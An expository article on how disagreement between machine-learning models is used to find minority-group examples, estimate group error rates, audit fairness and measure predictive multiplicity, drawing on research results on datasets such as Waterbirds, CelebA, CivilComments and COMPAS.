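LaBonte and colleagues use disagreement to find examples for retraining a network's last layer. Their method, *selective last-layer finetuning*, does not need to know the group of the examples it trains on:

1. Train a network and save an early copy of it, after 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples and choose the 20, 100 or 500 on which their predicted probabilities differ most.
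3. Obtain the correct labels for these examples only.
4. Continue training the last layer of the finished network on them, with both classes (or all three, on MultiNLI) appearing equally often.

A small validation set with group labels is still necessary for choosing settings such as the number of examples.

The early copy is useful because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and these often include the spurious feature. Methods that select the early copy's mistakes assume that it does badly on the minority group. This assumption fails on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. Disagreement can work whether accuracy on the minority group rises or falls during training, as the theorem suggests.

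This table shows how many of the chosen examples came from the worst group, or from the worst two on Waterbirds and MultiNLI:

| Share from the worst groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out examples | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Chosen by disagreement with the early copy | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |
| Chosen because the finished network was wrong | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
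| Equal group sizes | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Disagreement raised the share on all four datasets, but on CelebA and MultiNLI the chosen examples were still far from balanced. LaBonte and colleagues also compared the finished network with versions of itself with some of the last layer's inputs randomly switched off, which raised the share on CelebA to 13%.

Selecting the network's mistakes found more worst-group examples on CelebA and CivilComments, but these were not always useful. On CivilComments, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%, compared with 79.1% for disagreement. After finetuning, the network still got less than 1% of the selected mistakes right on CivilComments and MultiNLI. The frozen features may lack the information needed to classify these examples, or some of the labels may be wrong.

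### Random selection does almost as well

The gains over ordinary class-balanced training look impressive until one compares them with random selection. In this table, the ordinary training also used the held-out data:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class-balanced training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Finetuning on random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
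| Finetuning on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting, with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Examples selected at random gave about four fifths as much improvement as those selected by disagreement on Waterbirds and CelebA, and slightly more on CivilComments. MultiNLI was the only dataset where random selection made results worse and selection by disagreement improved them. These are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation for random selection was 6.4 points on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI, so even the differences on those two datasets are uncertain.

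Accuracy also depended on how disagreement was measured. The results above use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident disagreement heavily. With the simple difference in probabilities that the theorem uses, accuracy on CelebA was only 72.9%. Average accuracy over the four datasets was 77.5% with this simpler measure, 79.2% with random selection and 81.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem may therefore explain why selecting by disagreement finds minority examples, but it does not explain most of the gain in accuracy.

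*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation. It examines why retraining on held-out data had helped even when those data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. The researchers found little sign that a network's features for training images collapse towards the average of each class during normal training. They had initially suspected such a collapse, which would favour the majority group.

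They then varied the balance between groups in the training and held-out data while keeping the total amounts constant. Retraining the last layer tended to help only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When both sets had the same mix of groups and classes were not balanced, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference on each of the four datasets.

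The earlier gains had two sources. On Waterbirds, the held-out data were already better balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had trained on repeated copies of the rarer class, which can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy. Retraining only the last layer avoids this, so part of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline.

Hill and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with random selection, but their explanation fits random selection well. Random examples have the same mix as the whole held-out set, and the finetuning then balances the classes. On CelebA, men are about 6% of blond people in the training data, so when blond people get half the weight, blond men get about 3%, up from 0.9%. That is a larger increase than selecting by disagreement produced, which was from 1% to 2%.

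Even a few more minority examples can help a lot. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on 368 CelebA faces, worst-group accuracy was 78.2% when 23 of the faces were blond men and 88.7% when 92 were. So selecting examples by disagreement could be valuable where it yields many more minority examples than random selection. Hill and colleagues regard it as one way to improve the balance between groups, but did not test it separately. They also found a few cases that balance alone may not explain, so which examples are chosen may matter too.

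*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses only one network. It flags images for which the trained network is sensitive to small changes in the input, and gives them more weight in retraining. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as there were in the minority groups, but giving extra weight to a majority image that the network already classifies correctly does little harm. The result comes from one dataset and a single run, with no matched comparison to other methods.

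### Mislabelled examples

Selecting the examples a network gets wrong is a much less effective way to find minority-group examples when the labels contain errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out examples belong to a minority group, and a network is wrong on 60 of them and on 200 of the others. The minority then makes up 23% of its mistakes. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, apparent mistakes rise to about 1,200, and the minority's share falls to 5%. The flipped labels would not change the disagreement between two already trained models.

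Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that wrong labels affect the version of LaBonte and colleagues' method that selects mistakes, because it keeps the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabeled. To fix this, Stromberg and colleagues first replace each label with the most common label among the examples with the most similar features, then select the mistakes. This works when the features separate the classes well. But if blond men's features resembled those of dark-haired men more than those of blond women, it could replace correct labels with wrong ones.

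A model's uncertainty, rather than its mistakes, can also help identify minority-group examples. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a simplified linear model with many features, the examples with the most uncertain predictions are mostly ones that the model cannot classify using spurious features, such as a cow in a desert. Wrong labels are no more common among these uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among examples with a high loss. On Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% wrong labels were enough to impair methods based on high loss.

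Two models can be uncertain and still agree, for example when both give a probability of 0.5. Oh and colleagues also warn that neural networks can memorise wrong labels and be overconfident about minority examples, in which case uncertainty no longer identifies the right examples. Their method therefore penalises overconfidence and uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

Disagreement can also be a sign of wrong labels. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) found that measuring an ensemble's uncertainty while randomly switching off parts of each network was very effective at identifying them. This may be because some networks have memorised a wrong label while others still predict the right class. High disagreement on *training* examples may therefore point to labelling errors rather than a minority group.

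The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested methods designed to tolerate wrong labels on a task where the minority group made up 30% of the data. Results for the majority group barely worsened while fewer than 25% of its labels were wrong, but results for the minority group worsened steadily as label errors increased.

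### Committees of biased models

Some methods deliberately train a model to rely on spurious features and use its mistakes to find minority examples. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks together. The first network's loss emphasises examples that are already easy for it, which strengthens its reliance on simple spurious features. The second network's loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first network.

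A single biased model can be unreliable. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that biased models with different random starting values used different parts of a face to classify a person's sex, with one relying on the lips and another on the hair. These two models can disagree about a woman with short hair and lipstick even though both rely on a spurious feature. Lee and colleagues therefore train several biased models briefly, typically five, and remove any example that is difficult for most of them. They then train a new biased model on the remaining data, which makes it rely more consistently on the spurious feature.

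Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, use a committee throughout training. For CelebA, it has 40 small classifiers on top of one frozen network, each trained at first on a random 300 images. Such a sample contains only two or three blond men on average, so most members learn to rely on sex. The main classifier then gives each training example the weight

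1/(share of the committee that is right + 0.02).

This rewards shared errors rather than disagreement, as the following table shows for a large committee on a two-class task:

| Share of the committee that is right | Weight in training | Chance that two members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 50% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 18% |
| 0% | 50 | 0% |

An example that every committee member misclassifies receives the highest weight, even though the members don't disagree about it. This weighting can therefore identify minority examples that disagreement misses. But it requires a label for every example, and it would give the same high weight to an ordinary example with a wrong label.

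On CelebA, the same frozen network reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.5% with ordinary training. Using one biased model raised this to 64.1%, and using the committee raised it to 81.3%. This comparison overstates the effect of adding members, because the single-model method weighted every mistake equally. But when Kim and colleagues kept the weighting formula the same, accuracy still rose with committee size, levelling off at about 40 members.

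Accuracy rose further, to 85.5%, when the committee also learned from the main classifier's predictions. As the main classifier improves, the committee stops giving high weights to examples the classifier already handles well. Accuracy improved for minority groups but fell from 94.2% to 90.6% on examples that fit the spurious pattern. On four other image tests, the full method changed accuracy by less than two points compared with ordinary training on the same frozen features.

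Focusing training on the exceptions can also teach a model the opposite mistake. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a tube that removes the air, so a network may learn to rely on the drain. A second network trained only on the exceptions would be shown collapsed lungs without drains and drains without collapsed lungs, and could learn that a drain means the lung is not collapsed.

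To avoid this, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, train the new model on both kinds of example. It learns to agree with a council of biased classifiers where the council is right and to disagree where it is wrong. If *p* is the council's probability for the correct class and *q* is the new model's, the loss for an example is

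−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)).

The first term rewards the correct answer and has the most weight when the council is right. The second rewards the new model for giving the opposite answer and has the most weight when the council is wrong. In seven tests on four medical datasets, this method outperformed competing methods that did not use labels for the spurious feature.

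Luo and colleagues prove that the new model learns the real signs of disease if the council's predictions depend only on the spurious feature. This condition is hard to meet in practice. Lee and colleagues found that even when only 1% of the training images broke the spurious pattern, the biased model learned something from them and relied less on the spurious feature.

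## Inferring a group's error rate from disagreement

If models often disagree about a minority group because they have learned too little about it, it is tempting to reason backwards. A hospital might notice that its two programs disagree more about older patients than younger ones and conclude, without waiting for a single biopsy, that they make more mistakes about older patients. On a two-class task, the argument would go like this:

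1. When two models disagree about someone, one of them is wrong.
2. In every group, the disagreement rate equals the models' average error.
3. When two models agree, they are right.
4. The labels that the models learn from are correct.

The argument needs only one of its two middle steps, because either would let an auditor rank groups by disagreement. If models were always right when they agreed, their average error rate would be half their disagreement rate. For the two rates to be equal, the models must make half their errors on the same examples. Both steps can hold only if the models make no errors.

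### What disagreement proves

On any two-class task, the average error of two programs is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree about 20% of older patients and 6% of younger ones, their average error is at least 10% for the older group and at least 3% for the younger. But the younger group could still have the higher error, because both programs may be wrong about many of the same younger patients, and those errors don't produce disagreement.

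Labels for just one group can be enough to show which group the programs do worse on. Suppose biopsies show that the programs' average error for younger patients is 7%. The programs must then do worse on older patients, which the hospital can know without biopsying any of them. But if the programs disagreed about only 2% of older patients, that would not show that they did well on that group.

The bound also applies only to the two programs' average error rate. One could be right about every older patient while the other is wrong about 20% of them, so the hospital cannot tell from the disagreement rate which program to replace.

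### When disagreement equals error

Although disagreement can be anything up to twice the average error, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate data disagreed about as often as they erred. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on identical data. Here are their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

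| What differed between the networks | Average error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The disagreement rate even tracked small changes in error when the team varied settings such as the width and depth of the networks.

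Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Imagine training a very large number of copies of a network, and let *q* be the share of copies that call a given lesion malignant. The copies are calibrated, in the sense needed here, if a share *q* of the lesions with that vote share really are malignant. Now consider all the lesions with the same *q*:

- *Disagreement.* Two random copies disagree if the first says "malignant" and the second "benign", or the reverse. The probability is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
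- *Error.* A share *q* of the lesions are malignant, and a random copy misses each of these with probability 1 − *q*. The other 1 − *q* are benign, and a random copy gets each of these wrong with probability *q*. The total is again 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The two rates are equal for every value of *q*, so they are equal overall. The true label behaves like one more copy's prediction, so a copy disagrees with it as often as with another copy. If 80% of the copies predict "malignant", both rates are 32%. This is the error rate of a typical copy, whereas a majority vote would be wrong about only 20% of these lesions.

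Jiang and colleagues prove that when calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ by at most a particular average of the calibration error over the classes. This limit can be loose. For the networks that differed only in their starting values, the limit was 9.8 percentage points, but the actual difference was 3.0. If an auditor knew only that the limit was 9.8 points in each of two groups, the groups' disagreement rates would have to differ by more than 19.6 points to prove that their error rates differed.

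### Calibration within each group

The theorem holds for any set of people on which the copies are calibrated, so it can apply to a single group. But calibration over all patients does not guarantee calibration within each group. In this invented example, 80% of the copies call every lesion malignant:

| | Share of patients | Malignant | Disagreement rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 90% | 85% | 32% | 29% |
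| Minority group | 10% | 35% | 32% | 59% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 32% | 32% |

Over all patients, the copies are perfectly calibrated and their disagreement rate equals their error rate. But they make errors about twice as often in the minority group, and this difference can't be inferred from the disagreement rates.

In general, if a share *r* of the lesions with vote share *q* are malignant, then

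average error − disagreement rate = (*q* − *r*)(2*q* − 1).

When most copies predict "malignant" but the share of lesions that are malignant is smaller than the share of copies predicting it, both factors are positive, so the error rate is higher than the disagreement rate. Disagreement therefore understates the error in exactly the groups where the copies are overconfident.

Photographs of a minority group can also differ so much from the rest that they are effectively a different kind of data. Jiang and colleagues tested this case with PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate except when they were trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos.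 An auditor without labels could not have identified these three exceptions.

### Checking calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular. They show that the disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its own vote shares were the true probabilities. Claiming that this equals the real error comes close to claiming that the ensemble is calibrated. A hospital needs labels for older patients to check the ensemble's calibration on them, and it could use those same labels to measure the error directly.

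Jiang and colleagues accept this in the final version of their paper, where they write that needing labels would "defeat the purpose" of the method. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data, but Kirsch and Gal found that it can fail even then. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The assumption is therefore weakest for the groups with the most disagreement, which an auditor would want to investigate.

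The same experiments also give some support for using disagreement to estimate error. As disagreement increased, the error rose almost linearly, and the gap between the two levelled off. Disagreement can therefore be a good guide to error in practice, even though calibration does not fully explain why.

### Disagreement compared with known errors

No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared plain disagreement rates with known error rates in demographic groups. The 2023 experiments by Ko and colleagues allow a similar comparison for groups of classes, using copies of the network ResNet18:

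| Classes | Disagreement rate | Error of a single network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, ten best | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR100, ten worst | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| TinyImageNet, ten best | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst | 33.2% | 83.4% |

Within each dataset, the group with the higher disagreement rate also has the higher error rate, but the gap in disagreement is smaller than the gap in error. On TinyImageNet, the disagreement rates differ by 24 points and the error rates by almost 68. Across datasets, a higher disagreement rate does not always mean a higher error rate. The networks disagree more on the worst classes of CIFAR100 than on those of TinyImageNet, but they make far fewer errors on the CIFAR100 classes.

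Disagreement could be even more misleading for the blond men in CelebA. Ko and colleagues' network classified only 9.4% of them correctly. When two networks disagree on this two-class task, one is right and the other is wrong, so two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most 18.9% of blond men. Over all faces, where accuracy was 92.0%, they can disagree on up to 16%. An auditor could therefore see almost the same disagreement rate for a group with a 91% error rate as for a whole dataset with an 8% error rate.

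### When models agree on wrong answers

Whether agreement is good evidence of correctness depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Two models that each misclassify about 10% of a group disagree on about 18% of it if their errors are independent, but never disagree if they make exactly the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured shared mistakes among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, where random wrong answers would match 12.7% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

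Models with more in common shared more mistakes. On the Hugging Face questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. Choosing models from different companies did not eliminate shared mistakes, because accurate models tended to make the same mistakes whoever built them.

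The study also graded language models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because some of their wrong answers matched the grader's. Models more accurate than the grader scored too low, because they lost points for being right where the grader was wrong. An audit that treats agreement as correctness would make the same two errors.

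More recent work on forecasting also finds strong dependence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that they were all right or all wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. That measure exaggerates how much the models share, because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. The errors of two forecasters who always said 50% would be perfectly correlated, even if neither knew anything about the other.

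Training models on the same data can make them fail the same people without changing each model's error rate. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict different facts about each person in US census data, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all trained on the same people with models that each trained on a separate random set. They measured overlap by dividing the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if errors were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, both should fail 1%, so a joint failure rate of 3% would give a ratio of 3.

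Models trained on the same people generally had higher ratios, with almost identical error rates. The overlap was much clearer in individuals' results than in racial groups' averages, which showed little of it.

Sharing a pretrained network had mixed effects on how many failures models shared. For predicting earrings and necklaces in CelebA, networks trained from scratch on CelebA shared more failures than those that started from CLIP, a pretrained image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of CelebA. Among models built on a pretrained network, linear classifiers on frozen features shared more failures than fully retrained networks, for both images and text. So classifiers that share a frozen network may agree partly because they inherit the same mistakes.

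### People whom every model fails

Toups and colleagues measured how often commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 all failed on the same example. In one test, systems from Amazon, Baidu and Google classified texts as positive or negative, with error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%. These figures imply that 7% to 9% of their unanimous answers were wrong, only slightly below the best single system's error rate of 11.0%.

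Difficult examples explain some of these shared failures. On a test of facial emotions, all three systems failed more often on faces about which human annotators disagreed, but they also failed on some faces about which the annotators were unanimous. Toups and colleagues could not test how many of the shared failures came from common training data or designs, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems.

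Improving one system did little to reduce the errors that all of them shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system gained 303 correct answers overall on the test above. Among the texts that both other systems got wrong, it corrected 78 but began to fail on another 78, so it made no net gain. Across all the datasets, only about 10% of a system's improvement came on examples that both other systems failed, although these made up 27% of the examples on which it could have improved. Disagreement can therefore fall as systems improve, while the people whom every system fails see almost no benefit.

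Hiring could exclude people in a similar way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each used a different language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

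The clearest case of shared errors hiding a group's disadvantage comes from Toups and colleagues, who compared two models on 656 skin-lesion images with biopsy results. For the darkest skin, the models were both wrong 8.2 points more often than independent errors would predict, and for the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. Each point of extra shared error lowers disagreement by two points if the error rates stay the same. The models therefore disagreed about 16 points less on the darkest skin, and 3 points more on the lightest, than independent models with the same error rates would have. Earlier work had found that models performed worst on the darkest skin in these images, so an auditor who relied on disagreement would have underestimated the problem where it was greatest. The exact figures are uncertain because each skin-tone category contains only some of the images.

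Two dermatologists who judged the same images also shared many errors, more than the models did, but the overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. So replacing one model with a doctor would not make the errors independent either.

### When the labels are biased

Models can agree on a mistake because their training labels contain it. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in every man who has it but in only 70% of the women who do, and two models learn to reproduce the doctors' records perfectly. The models never disagree, and their error rate measured against the records is zero for both sexes, but they miss 30% of the women who have the disease.

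Suppose a third program, trained on a more reliable test, finds the women the doctors missed. It disagrees with the other two about exactly those women, so the disagreement does show that there are errors. But anyone who checks the disputed cases against the doctors' records will conclude that the third program made them.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the general point that when measurement is biased, a model can predict the recorded data accurately and still be systematically wrong about the real population. Nobody can detect this from the recorded data without already knowing how the bias works. Random labelling errors, by contrast, tend to make models disagree.

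One way to look for biased labels is to count the confident model predictions that differ from them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies this to images in which annotators have outlined an object. It trains models on part of the data and uses them to predict the outlines in the rest. It then compares groups by how many pixels have labels that conflict with confident predictions, and by whether the human outlines seem too large or too small. This can reveal careless or inconsistent annotation of one group. But if annotators outlined every object in a group too small, the models could learn to do the same, and their predictions would rarely conflict with the labels.

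Even when the labels are correct, a good model can have different error rates for different groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some groups than others if the groups differ in how common or predictable the outcome is. They also warn that results can be misleading when the data leave out part of the population, for instance because some patients never reach a specialist.

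### Group membership and sample size

Comparing disagreement between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. An auditor who knows this can also measure the statistical parity difference, which requires neither labels nor a second model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates the largest such difference between any two groups by choosing which unlabelled examples to run through the model. This method still needs enough information about every group, including the smallest.

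The recorded groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) grouped chest X-rays and skin lesions by similarities in a network's features, without using labels or patient records. Performance differed more between these groups than between recorded groups such as the two sexes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found that a model's accuracy at detecting enlarged hearts ranged from 61% to 92% across such groups. Part of this range may reflect how common the condition was, which varied from 8% to 61%. Measuring the model's accuracy in these groups still requires labels.

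Small groups also make disagreement rates imprecise. A rate of 10% measured on 100 people has a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 3 percentage points,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. If two groups of 100 both have a true rate of 10%, their measured rates can easily differ by 8 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 15%, an auditor would need about 680 people in each group.

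It is easier to add people to a sample when measuring disagreement than when measuring error, since nobody has to label them. Comparing more pairs of models on the same 100 people helps less than adding people, because it only improves the estimate of disagreement about those 100, who may be unrepresentative of their group. Comparing many groups adds false alarms. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, one will on average look significant at the 5% level.

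### Choosing which cases to label

Disagreement between models can help in choosing which examples to label when labels are limited, but it does not establish whether a model is fair. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose as few as 20 examples for improving a model. Labelling only the disagreements does not work for measuring a group's error, however. On a two-class task, exactly one of two models is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error on those examples is 50% in every group. The labels show which model is better but give no information about the errors the two share.

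An auditor can find those by labelling a random sample of the cases where the models agree. The average error then follows from

average error = ½ × disagreement rate + (1 − disagreement rate) × share of agreements that are wrong.

Suppose two programs disagree on 20% of 1,000 unlabelled older patients. The hospital gets biopsies for 100 of the patients on whom they agree, and finds that both programs are wrong on 6 of them. The shared error is 80% × 6% = 4.8%, and the average error is half the disagreement rate plus the shared error, or 10% + 4.8% = 14.8%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for biopsies of 100 patients chosen at random. The hospital would need almost twice as many random biopsies to get the same precision.

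More complex methods also combine a few labels with many unlabelled examples. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses the labelled examples in each group to learn how the true outcome depends on the model's score and other information about a person. It then fills in the expected outcome for each person without a label. This helps most when the filled-in values are accurate.

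*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) comes closer to testing whether several models can reveal how well they perform on a group. It uses the scores of several classifiers and some labels to estimate the probability of each true outcome. In a test on predictions of critical outcomes for hospital patients, it reduced the error in estimating performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labeled examples alone. These gains came from a statistical model of the scores and labels, so they do not show that raw disagreement would have worked.

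Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use disagreement to reduce how often an auditor must query a commercial model. Their method, BAFA, estimates the difference in AUC between two groups:

1. Run a small, balanced set of examples through the audited model and record its scores.
2. Train two stand-in models that both approximately reproduce these scores. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
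3. Run the examples on which the two stand-ins disagree most through the audited model, and add its scores to the record.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together, and report the midpoint.

On CivilComments, with a deliberately biased model, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error of its estimate below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. Most of this reduction came from the stand-in models, since using them with balanced random samples took 457 queries. Choosing examples by disagreement reduced that by a further two thirds.

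BAFA's advantage over balanced sampling was smaller when the team audited OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for balanced sampling. The true gap in this audit was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the number of labels, because the auditor still needs the correct answer and the group for the examples in the pool. The disagreement is between the two stand-ins, and it shows where the audited model's behaviour is still uncertain, not where that model is wrong.

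## Unequal disagreement as unfair treatment

Disagreement between models can be a problem regardless of what it shows about their errors. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models, and one would approve a customer's loan while the other would refuse it. If the bank happens to use the second, the refusal depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the customer. This is an example of *predictive multiplicity*, in which models that perform about equally well give the same person different predictions.

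Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, point out that US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The customer can object to such a refusal even if it is unclear which model is right. A group may also have a complaint. If the choice of model decides the outcome for women more often than for men, women face arbitrary decisions more often, even if error rates are equal.

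### Two measures of arbitrariness

*Self-consistency* is the chance that two models, trained in the same way on different samples of the data, agree about a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate it by training *B* models and counting how many predict each class. If *B*₀ predict "refuse" and *B*₁ predict "approve", then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1)).

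If all 100 models would approve a customer, that customer's self-consistency is 100%. A split of 90 to 10 gives 82%, and an even split gives 49.5%. A group's average self-consistency is one minus the average disagreement rate between pairs of models, so calculating it doesn't require the right answers.

*Ambiguity* is the share of people about whom at least two models in a set disagree. It can be far higher than the disagreement rate of any pair. Suppose 20 models each misclassify a different 5% of people on a two-class task. Any two of them disagree about only 10% of people, but the ambiguity is 100%, because for each person one model is wrong and the other 19 are right. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen even if every model is equally accurate for every group.

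### Which groups get unstable predictions

Cooper and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data, drew 101 random samples from the training data with replacement, and trained a model on each. They then compared the 101 predictions for every person in the test data, and repeated the procedure with ten different splits.

With random forests, about half of the people in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, had a self-consistency below 70%. For nearly a quarter, the prediction was close to a coin flip. But the distributions of self-consistency were almost identical for white and non-white defendants. On the Adult income dataset, predictions for men were much less stable than predictions for women. Cooper and colleagues rarely found large differences between groups on their other tasks.

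Others have found instability concentrated in minority groups. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), low self-consistency was twice as common among Asian people as in any other racial group in the UTKFace photographs. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues retrained language models that detect toxic comments, changing only the random seed. Changing the seed could change the decision on about 30% of the texts, and did so more often for those on LGBTQ topics than for those labelled as hostile to women or men. The models sometimes disagreed even where human annotators were unanimous, so the instability does not come only from texts that are hard to judge.

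Multiplicity can also affect *recourse*, the changes an applicant could make to get a better decision. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) looks for changes that would lead to a better decision from several competing models at once. The success rate differed between groups, and this gap was generally larger than the average gap for a single model.

### Abstaining on unstable cases

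Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to take a majority vote of the models but make no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below a chosen level. They used 75%, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. In this table, the first figure is for a typical single random forest on everyone, and the second is for the vote on the people it still classified:

| | COMPAS, non-white | COMPAS, white | Adult, women | Adult, men |
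|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 53.9% | 53.6% | 11.2% | 28.4% |
| Error | 36.9% → 23.3% | 35.9% → 23.9% | 9.0% → 4.2% | 21.2% → 10.7% |
| Positive predictions | 48.0% → 45.6% | 35.0% → 21.3% | 9.8% → 4.8% | 29.8% → 21.9% |
| Positive cases missed | 39% → 27% | 51% → 54% | 46% → 46% | 37% → 29% |

Errors fell sharply in every group, and on the Adult dataset the gap in error between the sexes fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. Cooper and colleagues conclude that once they account for arbitrariness, most standard fairness datasets are close to fair, even without a fairness method.

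That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. On COMPAS, abstaining on unstable cases widened the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions (here, "will reoffend") from 13.0 points to 24.3. Unstable cases get a positive prediction about half the time in either group, so including them pulls the two rates together.

The last row of the table also looks worse than the published results because it gives errors as a share of high earners, not of the whole group. Cooper and colleagues' false positives and false negatives add up to the total error, so they are shares of the whole group. Among women in Adult, 9.8% initially got a positive prediction, 5.3% were false negatives and 3.7% were false positives, so 9.8 + 5.3 − 3.7 = 11.4% were high earners. A single model missed 5.3/11.4 = 46% of them. In the published figures, abstaining shrank the gap in false negatives between the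 sexes from 6.3 points to 4.1. As a share of high earners, the gap grew from roughly 10 points to 17, because the system missed a smaller share of high-earning men but just as large a share of high-earning women.

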